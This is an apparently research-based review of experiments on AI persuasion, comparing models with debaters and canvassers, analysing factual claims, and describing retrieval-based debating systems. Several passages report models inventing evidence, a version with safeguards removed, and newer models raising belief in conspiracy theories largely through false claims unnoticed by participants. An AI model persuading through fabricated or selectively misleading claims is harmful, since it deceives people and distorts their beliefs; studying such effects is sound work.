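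The rules prohibited participants from searching the web or using AI tools, so a human persuader who knew nothing about a trivia question had to bluff, while Claude could use whatever it had learned in training. The result therefore reflects differences in knowledge as well as persuasive skill. The human persuaders were also laypeople. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the humans did not. Liu and colleagues link this decline to quiz takers discovering that Claude's advice was unreliable.

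*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 text debates of six turns each. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is a statistical tie. One hundred debates cannot produce a fraction of a percent, so the figure probably counts the raters' 500 individual verdicts. If those verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, but it is larger in practice because five raters judged the same debate.

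The model had the sixth-highest average score of the 21 debaters. Each person debated it only about five times, so some of the five people who scored higher may have been lucky. Raters generally gave the model higher marks than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same marks for persuasiveness, originality and use of evidence. An evidence library might help a model that argues fluently but has no better evidence than its opponent, although the experiment did not test one.

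Debates also differ from ordinary persuasion because the opponent can answer. If a model cites a misleading figure about bus fares, a good debater can point that out before the rater decides. Each participant heard from only one side in the consultant study, the quiz, and the largest experiments with human experts.

### The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and revised their paper, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, in November. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy proposals, each worded to include a drawback. One proposal would raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs had to work into their late sixties. In each conversation, a participant exchanged typed messages with one partner, without being told whether it was a person or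 a model. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The persuading models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.20.

The debaters helped choose the proposals that every group argued for, by discussing the options and voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. This should have helped the debaters more than the canvassers, who had no say in the choice.

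The table shows what each group received and how it performed. The practice conversations were with real participants, but the coached debaters also practised against the AI.

| Human group | People | Hourly pay | Notice and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days; 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
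| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days; no paid research or practice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days; 8 paid hours of research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks; 16 paid hours in total; about 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. Someone as persuasive as the models would have received £15, and the debaters averaged about £8.50 before coaching. These rewards make lack of effort a much weaker explanation for the humans' lower persuasiveness than it was in the early studies.

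The models moved participants about 13 points relative to the control group, roughly one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. The 95% confidence interval for the models' lead over the debaters is 3.1 to 6.1 points, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation. The lead is an average across models of different ages and abilities, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, presumably had a larger one.

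The canvassers' result is more surprising because they had the most practical experience and by far the highest pay, yet they were less persuasive than the debaters and slightly less persuasive than the tournament winners. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these three groups is uncertain. But years of face-to-face conversations evidently did not give the canvassers a large advantage in text chats about policy, for which they had a week's notice and no paid preparation.

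To check whether the group averages hid a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader in the lay and debater groups. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had one for each experiment. None was above the models' average. The highest, 9.9 points for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below it.

Debaters in the first experiment held about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person's persuasiveness precisely, so the researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average. This removes a lot of noise, but it also makes an exceptional person look more ordinary. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average. If everyone had been as persuasive as the models, chance would have produced about 16 such results. The data therefore contain no sign of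 a person who could out-persuade the models, although a rare one might have gone unnoticed.

The models led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was largest among people who started out unconvinced. It was 8.7 points for a participant a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for one three quarters of the way up. Part of this difference could be because people who already agree have less room to move. The models were also better at changing opponents' minds, which is often a campaign's main goal. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

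### Coaching the debaters

People might catch up after studying how models argue. Go and chess players learned from machines that beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could too. Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool.

The tool showed debaters the transcripts of their earlier conversations and how far each participant's attitude had moved. At any point in a transcript, they could see what the AI would have written in their place. They could also read the AI's instructions and chat with it. Afterwards, they argued for the same proposals again under the same incentives.

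After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved at all. In an analysis of the first two experiments, the models' lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The lead of 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that also includes the canvassers' experiment.) When the researchers limited the models to human typing speed and message length, the coached debaters matched them, which suggests that technique was not the main reason the debaters had been less persuasive.

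Eight hours is a short time to change a style of argument that the debaters had developed over an average of nine years. The tool also reported attitude change after single conversations, and one participant may move 20 points for reasons unrelated to what the debater wrote. A debater would have trouble telling good arguments from lucky ones using 20 such results. Results from thousands of participants would give a team better information, but the coaching experiment did not provide them.

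### Asking for real money

The policy experiments may have been unfair to canvassers, whose usual job is to raise money. In their final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm whose staff had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to donate to Save the Children.

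Claude was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. In the revised paper, Claude raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or almost 15 pence more per participant, and was more than three times as effective. An earlier version reported a lead of 10.8 points, with effects of 17.2 for Claude and 6.4 for the canvassers. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. The ratio is particularly uncertain because the canvassers' effect in the earlier version was barely distinguishable from zero, and a small change in that effect can move the ratio from nearly three to more than three.

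Participants also rated their partners on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as arousing emotion or helping someone make a concrete plan. Claude received higher ratings than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one.

This is better evidence about action than a rating on a scale, because participants gave up money they could have kept. But the stakes were very low. The pound was a bonus the researchers had just given them, and nobody had to enter bank details or commit to a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that results might differ for large or recurring donations. The charity was also the only familiar part of the task for the canvassers, who in a text chat could not use their voices, their faces or the mild awkwardness people feel when refusing someone in person.

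### What each side could draw on

None of these experiments gave people and models the same evidence library. In the 2026 experiments, the models most likely relied on what they had learned in training. Hackenburg and colleagues describe software that used web search to check claims after the conversations, but they do not mention giving the persuading models a search tool. The models also began their replies in under a second, which left hardly any time to find and read documents.

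The debaters had to find their own material. They were paid for eight hours of research across ten proposals, or 48 minutes each, which is enough to read a few reports and note the best figures. They had three weeks' notice and could do more research unpaid. The canvassers had a week's notice and no paid research time. By contrast, a model can argue all ten proposals without preparation, using any fact it reliably learned in training.

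With equal access, both sides would have the same documents and a good search tool, and the people would have enough time to use them. In the experiments, the debaters lacked a prepared library and the time to master one. The models probably lacked a library too, so their win cannot show that retrieval makes a model more persuasive. It may mean that the models would win without retrieval, which supports the broad claim but leaves its premise about searching documents untested.

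The models had one advantage from earlier trials. In the policy experiments, the researchers instructed them to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that previous research had found most effective for changing attitudes. The debaters first saw those instructions during the coaching. At that stage they also had a record of how participants had responded to their own arguments, which the models lacked. Neither side had survey data showing which concerns mattered most to the public, or results from large trials of competing arguments about the same proposals.

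The earlier comparisons came no closer to giving humans and models equal access to evidence. The political consultants and GPT-4 received a brief without supporting evidence, and the human persuaders in the quiz could not look anything up.

### Objections to the comparison

Text may be a poor medium for human persuaders. A canvasser at a front door can notice hesitation, change tone and hold someone's attention, but can do none of this in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues respond that text matters in its own right because political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. They also cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These findings make it less likely that speech would reverse the result,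 but the studies compared people only with other people. A direct contest in speech could still turn out differently, since people speak much faster than they type.

The experts were also strangers to the participants, whereas a doctor messaging a patient usually already knows them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the models' advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. This limitation matters less for the claim, because people who receive a leaflet from a consulting firm have usually never heard of whoever wrote it.

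The ban on copying and pasting is a more serious problem for a comparison with prepared writing. The researchers acknowledge that it may have slowed the human persuaders, who also could not type while waiting for a reply. These rules were reasonable for a test of live conversation, but they limited the benefit of preparation, at which a team should excel.

The researchers found less support for other possible explanations. The human persuaders did not become less effective over a series of conversations, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they lost. Participants waited longer for a human partner than for a model, but this did not change the models' advantage. In the first two experiments, more participants dropped out of the conversations with humans than out of the others, but the models were still more persuasive under assumptions about the dropouts that were unfavourable to the models.

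The written experiments avoided the typing problem, and the models' lead was much smaller in them. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 tied with amateurs, while GPT-4 tied with consultants on the positions the consultants probably believed in. These results don't show that people can match newer models when they have time to write, because the models tested date from 2022 and 2023, and those that beat the debaters were mostly much newer. None of these studies compared a 2026 model with experts who had time to draft and revise a text.

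None of them tested an expert team either. The debaters discussed together which proposals to argue, but each held their conversations alone. A team would have needed to outperform an elite debater by about 4.6 points to match the models' average in those experiments.

A rough calculation suggests that a team could match the models by choosing the best of several drafts, but that this would be difficult. In the archive of campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. If a team's drafts varied as much around an average of 8.3 points, a draft one standard deviation above average would achieve about 12.5 points, close to the models' 13. It is unknown whether policy arguments vary that much, and the individual debaters differed from one another far less. The team would also have to test its drafts to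 find the best one. A model's drafts could be tested in the same way, and a model can write a hundred in the time the team needs to write three.

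## Why more factual claims persuade, and whether the claims are true

In the policy experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2025 and 2026, the models averaged 294 words per message and the debaters 54. The models also made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 3 for the debaters. (The debaters' figure is calculated from the effect of later coaching, which added 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%.) An evidence library could make a model even more persuasive if those claims persuaded people, but it would add much less if they merely accompanied long, fluent replies.

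### Telling a model to argue with facts

The largest study of this question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Most participants talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and these conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

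The researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model in each conversation:

- present plenty of facts and evidence
- tell stories
- draw out the participant's views at length before arguing (a method called deep canvassing)
- connect the position to the participant's moral values
- show that similar or important people agree with it
- use the rhetoric of British parliamentary debates
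- use any, all or none of the techniques above
- simply be as persuasive as possible

Models instructed to use facts moved participants by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models simply told to be persuasive. The next-best instruction gained only 1.4 points over the plain one, and deep canvassing and moral values did worse than giving no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that techniques such as stories and listening may work less well when a machine uses them, so these results do not show that the techniques are weak in general. A reduced effect is especially plausible for personal stories told by a chatbot.

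The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from the models' messages, and it found 466,769. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also counted and rated the claims in 198 of the messages. Their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, so the automated figures are good enough for comparing averages.

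Instructions that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of attitude change (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and instruction, and 75% among commercial models.

However, the researchers randomized the instructions, not the claims. An instruction to use facts also changes a reply's length, tone and structure, and any of these might have contributed to the gain in persuasion.

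### Slowing the model down

In a more direct test in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the speed and message length of the elite debaters. The debaters had taken about a minute and a half over each reply, so the software delayed each of these models' messages by a random time that averaged 92 seconds.

Message length was harder to control. The target was 51 words, but when the researchers asked for messages of roughly that length, some models regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day, using this formula:

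target = (debaters' average − *p* × model's average so far) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words by the halfway point. Its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its final average down to 51. The method matches the averages without making every message the same length. In the end, the slowed models averaged 55 words per message, and the coached debaters averaged 59.

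Under these limits, the models' claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead). The slower conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 at full speed, so participants did not cut them short.

Participants also rated the slowed models about 12 points lower than the full-speed ones on argument strength and on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower, and the slowed models seemed more human. This suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information participants received.

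But the limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. A participant who waits a minute and a half for each reply has more time to think of objections. A 55-word message also has less room for facts, examples, explanations and answers to those objections. Testing speed and length separately would require two more versions of the model, one that wrote long messages slowly and one that wrote short messages immediately.

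The tie also counts against the idea that the number of claims decides who wins. After coaching, the debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, compared with the slowed models' 12, yet they were equally persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, the slowed models should have led by about 2.2 points, which is outside the confidence interval. The debaters must have had some other strength. They may have chosen better facts or explained them better, and an expert team could do the same.

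### Testing the statistical case

As noted in the first section, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Both figures come from only 13 averages, one for each group of human persuaders or version of the AI in the first two 2026 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted each group's average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, against its persuasive effect and fitted a straight line. On that scale, going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

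There were only 13 groups, and they differed in much more than their number of claims. The debaters had more training and preparation than the random laypeople, and the newest models were more capable in many ways than the oldest. Anything that improves along with the number of claims, such as clarity or relevance, would produce a similar line. The difference between 89% and 75% is also not strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because one or two unusual groups could account for it.

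A second analysis, of individual conversations, predicted each participant's final attitude from the number of claims and whether the persuader was a human or a model, adjusting for starting attitude and issue. It tested whether models remained ahead of humans who made equally many claims, as they should have if they had some advantage unrelated to the number of claims. With the slowed models left out, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than models at the same number of claims (95% confidence interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With the slowed models included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive (from 0.1 less to 3.0 more). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, whereas the models' lead over the human groups had been about 4 to 8 points.

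This is better evidence than the 13 averages, but humans and full-speed models rarely made similar numbers of claims, so the comparison depends on a statistical curve that spans the gap between about 5 claims and 37. The slowed models fall in that gap, and adding them reversed the direction of the estimate.

Second, nobody assigned the number of claims at random. An interested participant may ask more questions, receive more claims in reply, and be easier to persuade anyway. In that case, claims and persuasion would rise together even if the claims had no effect.

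Hackenburg and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. When they included the numbers of words and claims in the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone is a poorer explanation. Emphatic language did not explain the models' lead either, because the models used fewer words such as "completely" and "very" than the humans did. However, human persuaders who reported relying mainly on facts were no more persuasive than those who reported relying on stories, shared values or careful listening. Self-reports are a crude guide to what people wrote, but this result does not support the idea that a human can catch up simply by deciding to be factual.

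### Taking the facts away

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by removing facts from randomly chosen conversations. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this in *Just the Facts* (2026) with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with GPT-4, which argued against it.

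| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform the participant, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible while still persuasive | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

When the model was instructed not to use facts or logical argument, it lost about two thirds of its persuasive effect. The instruction removed both at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, so deliberate persuasion seems to have added little beyond the evidence.

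The results for short replies are harder to explain by the number of claims alone. Shortening the replies halved the number of words and reduced the claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation, but the effect did not fall. Costello and colleagues caution that their experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better than the ordinary conversation. If each claim added 0.30 points, losing 8.5 claims would have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, which is outside that range. Beliefs about conspiracies may respond differently from opinions on British policy, but this result suggests that having relevant facts matters more than having as many as possible.

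Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why a larger number of claims might persuade:

- Each claim could add a little to the total effect, in which case a persuader should simply include more of them.
- More claims could raise the chance of including the one that matters to a particular participant. A resident who cares only about traffic might ignore nine facts about youth employment and change their mind because of the tenth, about cars.
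- People could treat a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

The short replies fit the second explanation better than the first. The model read each participant's reasons before writing, so it could start with the facts that answered them and leave out the rest without losing much.

Which explanation is right also affects how an evidence library would help. If every claim adds something, the library helps by supplying more claims. If one relevant claim accounts for most of the persuasion, the library helps by making that claim easier to find, and information about the audience becomes valuable. If people respond mainly to the length of the list, plausible made-up claims would persuade as well as research findings, and the library would make the argument more accurate but not more persuasive.

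### When the extra claims are false

In the levers study, the models' claims were mostly accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100. But telling the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. The table shows the share of claims rated accurate. GPT-4.5 appears twice because it was in two of the experiments.

| Model | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
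| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts, but it still gave participants about twice as many accurate claims, along with more than four times as many inaccurate ones. It made more than 25 claims per conversation when given that instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates in the table, that is roughly 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate.

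The combinations that the researchers predicted would persuade most were also less accurate than average. They moved participants by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average combination moved participants by 9.4 points and made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The false claims might have caused the extra persuasion, or the models might have run out of reliable facts while trying to produce more. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. When they told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they just asked it for facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the study's other conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total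 number of claims.

Participants showed little sign of noticing which claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, their suspicions were almost unrelated to their partner's accuracy (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants couldn't easily check a figure in the middle of a chat, or tell an invented statistic from a real one by looking at it.

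People do not necessarily become more careful with experience, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a model that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust it, and followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, which readers of a campaign leaflet rarely get, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

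### Requiring the model to stay accurate

A persuader who avoids false claims might be at a disadvantage if people can't detect them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and talked with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first two experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

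| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to stay accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model could invent evidence, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it argued against them. The accuracy rule reduced its success at promoting them by roughly two thirds but had no clear effect on its success at arguing against them.

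Part of the reduction came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of its attempts to promote one, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but accuracy still reduced its effect to 64% of the standard model's.

The number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 in the second experiment to 12.0 in the third, averaged over both sides of the argument. This is evidence that people don't respond only to the quantity of claims. The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. But the drop in persuasion was large, and it appeared only on the side that the facts did not support.

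The result also suggests why this study's findings differ from those of the failed attempt to increase persuasion through fabrication. False claims may be most useful to someone defending a position with little real evidence. About 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, while supporters of most ordinary policies can find real facts to support them. A model arguing for free buses could probably replace an invented statistic with a real one and be almost as persuasive.

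Accurate claims can still mislead. When GPT-4o was told to stay accurate, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to selective emphasis and missing context.

A fourth experiment tested newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Of their claims, 41%, 82% and 89% respectively were false, so the model with the lowest share of false claims had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of its conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The three models willing to promote the theory are too few to establish a pattern, but their results show that a large effect does not require a high rate of false claims.

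### Information and action

Facts seem to do less to make people act than to raise their support. In the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, support tended to rise more in conditions where participants felt they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 15 conditions. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment.

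Information about the issue produced the fewest signatures, but the eight strategies differed much less in their effects on signing than on support. The best single technique, helping people plan when and how they would act, raised signing by 21 percentage points, only about 5 more than information did. The strategies' effects on support ranged from almost nothing to a clear increase. Choosing the wrong strategy would therefore matter less to a campaign that wanted signatures than to one that wanted to change opinions.

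The conversations also changed attitudes mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who did. A supporter of free buses might need a reminder or a reason to sign today, rather than another study of youth employment. Trial results on what gets supporters to act could help a persuader choose that reminder or reason.

### What retrieval might add

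An evidence library could change the number of claims in an argument, their accuracy, or both. It may not raise the number by much, because recent models already produce many claims from memory. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the levers study's persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the levers study. The newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, though the two studies were not a controlled comparison.

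A written argument also has limited space. The full-speed models in the 2026 chats made about 37 claims in 1,900 words, and at that rate a 200-word leaflet would contain about four. A library of 3,000 reports can't raise that number much, but it can supply better claims. The evidence from long conversations may therefore overstate how much the number of claims matters in leaflets and letters. In the levers study, 200-word messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved participants by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive.

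A single message can persuade more when it answers a particular person. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that one message from GPT-5.2, written in reply to a participant's stated reasons, had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Someone writing a leaflet for a whole city cannot respond to each resident, so they have to know in advance which concerns are common.

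Retrieval could improve accuracy by replacing figures the model recalls imperfectly with figures from real documents, but only if the documents are sound. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents with misleading sources and found that they adopted the false conclusion 61% of the time when the source looked like a research paper, compared with 37.5% when it looked like a post. Retrieving from bad studies could therefore make a model's errors look more credible.

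Better accuracy might not make the model more persuasive, because participants rarely notice false claims. When the evidence for a position is strong, retrieval could make the argument more truthful without changing its effect. When the evidence is weak, retrieval could make the model less persuasive, because it would no longer use claims it would otherwise have made up. If an experiment measured only attitudes, the first result would look like no improvement and the second like a failure.

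These findings are also fairly encouraging for the expert team. In the chats, the models could present dozens of claims before a debater had typed ten. Typing speed matters little to a team writing a leaflet, which can spend a week choosing four facts. To win there, a model would have to choose better facts or present them better, and the slowed models did not win that way against the coached debaters.

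## Arguing from retrieved studies and documents

A system that argues from documents has to find sentences that make good arguments before it writes. A library of 3,000 bus reports contains thousands of accurate sentences that would make poor ones. Some are about rail fares, some favour the opposing side, and many repeat one another. Researchers were building systems to sort through such material years before language models could write a convincing speech.

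### How a system turns documents into an argument

The systems differ in design, but most do some version of the same six jobs. For the bus campaign, the work might go like this:

1. The system searches for passages about free youth travel and about related subjects such as apprenticeships, because a useful study may never mention buses.
2. It sorts the passages by stance and quality. "Passenger numbers rose by 12%" supports the scheme if the buses were half empty, but counts against it if they were already full.
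3. It groups passages that make the same point, so that four studies of youth employment become one paragraph.
4. It chooses the strongest groups, puts them in order and writes the text.
5. It compares each claim with the passage behind it, then corrects or removes any claim that the passage does not support.
6. It lists what opponents are likely to argue, such as that pensioners still have to pay, and prepares a reply to each point.

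An early mistake can persist through all the later steps. If the software classifies an unfavourable study as favourable, the finished text may present it that way, and the final check may miss the error because the figures match the source.

### Project Debater

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's library as about 400 million newspaper articles from 2011 to 2018. Software split the articles into sentences and indexed each sentence by its words and by the people, organisations and Wikipedia topics it mentioned.

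Once the system received a debate topic, it retrieved sentences likely to contain arguments, and neural networks ranked them. It searched for claims, which take a side on the topic, and evidence, which gives a reason to believe a claim. Other programs then identified which side each sentence supported. The system also searched for related ideas, so a debate about America's two-party system could draw on articles about countries with many parties.

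The system had a second, much smaller library of arguments, quotations and analogies that people had written or edited for reuse. In a debate about banning something, for example, it could use a general argument that bans create black markets.

To build a speech, the system removed repetition, grouped similar sentences and named each group after a Wikipedia topic that was unusually common in it, such as poverty. It then placed the best groups in a fixed template. For rebuttals, it listed claims the opponent might make and matched each one with a response. During the debate, it converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which of those claims had come up, and used the matching responses.

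Across 78 test topics, about 42% of the system's words came from newspaper arguments, 27% from the library that people had prepared, and 18% from standard phrases. The rest was rebuttal. Much of what audiences heard was therefore the work of IBM's staff.

Project Debater lost a 2019 debate to Harish Natarajan after both sides had 15 minutes to prepare. The machine had no internet connection, and 416 people voted both before and after the debate, according to Government Technology's *Human Bests IBM's Project Debater AI in Public Showdown*. Support for preschool subsidies, which the machine argued for, fell from 79% to 62%, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019).

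Natarajan's side had many more votes to gain at the start, but that does not explain why the machine lost supporters. Many of those supporters may never have heard a good case against a popular policy, in which case any competent opponent could have had a similar effect.

A single debate is little evidence of how well a system performs, so Slonim and colleagues also collected ratings on the 78 topics. For each topic, crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) read up to nine opening speeches without knowing their sources. Fifteen workers rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system tested, including two that used the early language model GPT-2, but lower than expert human debaters.

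One of the other types of speech strung together arguments that Project Debater had retrieved, after people had removed any that were invalid or on the wrong side. These speeches scored lower than Project Debater's own, which people had not corrected in this way. Choosing, grouping and introducing the passages, with help from the staff-written material, evidently raised the ratings more than cleaning up the search results did.

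The researchers examined the system's mistakes on another 36 topics. In a debate about artificial insemination, it used arguments about livestock. In one about subsidising athletes, it focused on athletes' health problems and only partly addressed the subsidy. The speeches totalled an average of 1,496 words for the best-rated topics and 793 for the worst-rated, and the largest difference was in the amount of newspaper material. When the newspapers contained little on a subject, or the filters rejected most of it, the speeches were short and weak.

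### Agent4Debate and its human opponents

Language models removed the need for a fixed template because they can write a speech directly from notes. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent4Debate, a system for debates in Chinese that gives four copies of a model different instructions. The Searcher splits the topic into queries, sends them to a web search engine and organises the results. The Analyzer drafts an outline, and the Writer turns it into a speech and can request further searches. The Reviewer criticises the speech until it meets a set standard.

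The researchers tested the system against ten people with two to four years of training on debate teams. These debaters were much less accomplished than the international semifinalists in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but they had more time to prepare, with two days for each topic. Software transcribed their spoken arguments, and they read the system's replies as text.

Three experienced debate judges voted on each of the 30 debates between people and the system. The system averaged 1.78 of the three points available per debate, or about 59%, and the humans averaged 1.22. With so few debates, the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

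The result also depended on which model the system used. The judges ranked the humans fourth overall among ten competitors, behind the versions built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other four versions ranked below the humans, as did two simpler systems that also had web search.

An automatic judge built on GPT-4o mini scored the same 30 debates 2.58 to 0.42 against the humans, whereas human judges found the contest close. Zhang and colleagues think the automatic judge underrated the humans, partly because people rarely cite sources when they speak and transcription made their language look worse. They also suspect that human judges care more about logic and rebuttal.

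### Libraries of earlier arguments

Two later systems search records of past debates instead of the open web. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the transcripts of 1,000 formal Chinese debates. A model labelled the kinds of reasoning in each speech, such as expert opinion, analogy or cause and effect, and graded how well the speech used them.

When R-Debater answers an opponent, one copy of the model reduces the opponent's speeches to simple statements, such as "questioning authority causes disorder", and looks for gaps in the reasoning. Another copy searches the transcripts for similar debates and keeps those that contain highly graded reasoning. The system then drafts a reply, and another copy checks that the reply defends the assigned side, answers the opponent and uses the intended kind of reasoning.

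In a debate about whether young employees should challenge workplace culture, R-Debater retrieved a speech that said employee feedback had improved culture and productivity at the Chinese company Meituan. The example made the reply more specific, but its source was an earlier debater's speech. Checking claims against a library of such speeches confirms only that someone has made the argument before.

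Twenty members of a university debate association compared texts from four systems, all continuing the same debates. They preferred R-Debater 76% of the time, Agent4Debate 16%, and a model without documents 8%. They never chose a model that had retrieved transcripts pasted into its prompt. The exact percentages could come from as few as 38 choices (29, 6, 3 and 0), so the ranking of the other three systems is uncertain. People only rated the texts, so the study did not test R-Debater against a human debater.

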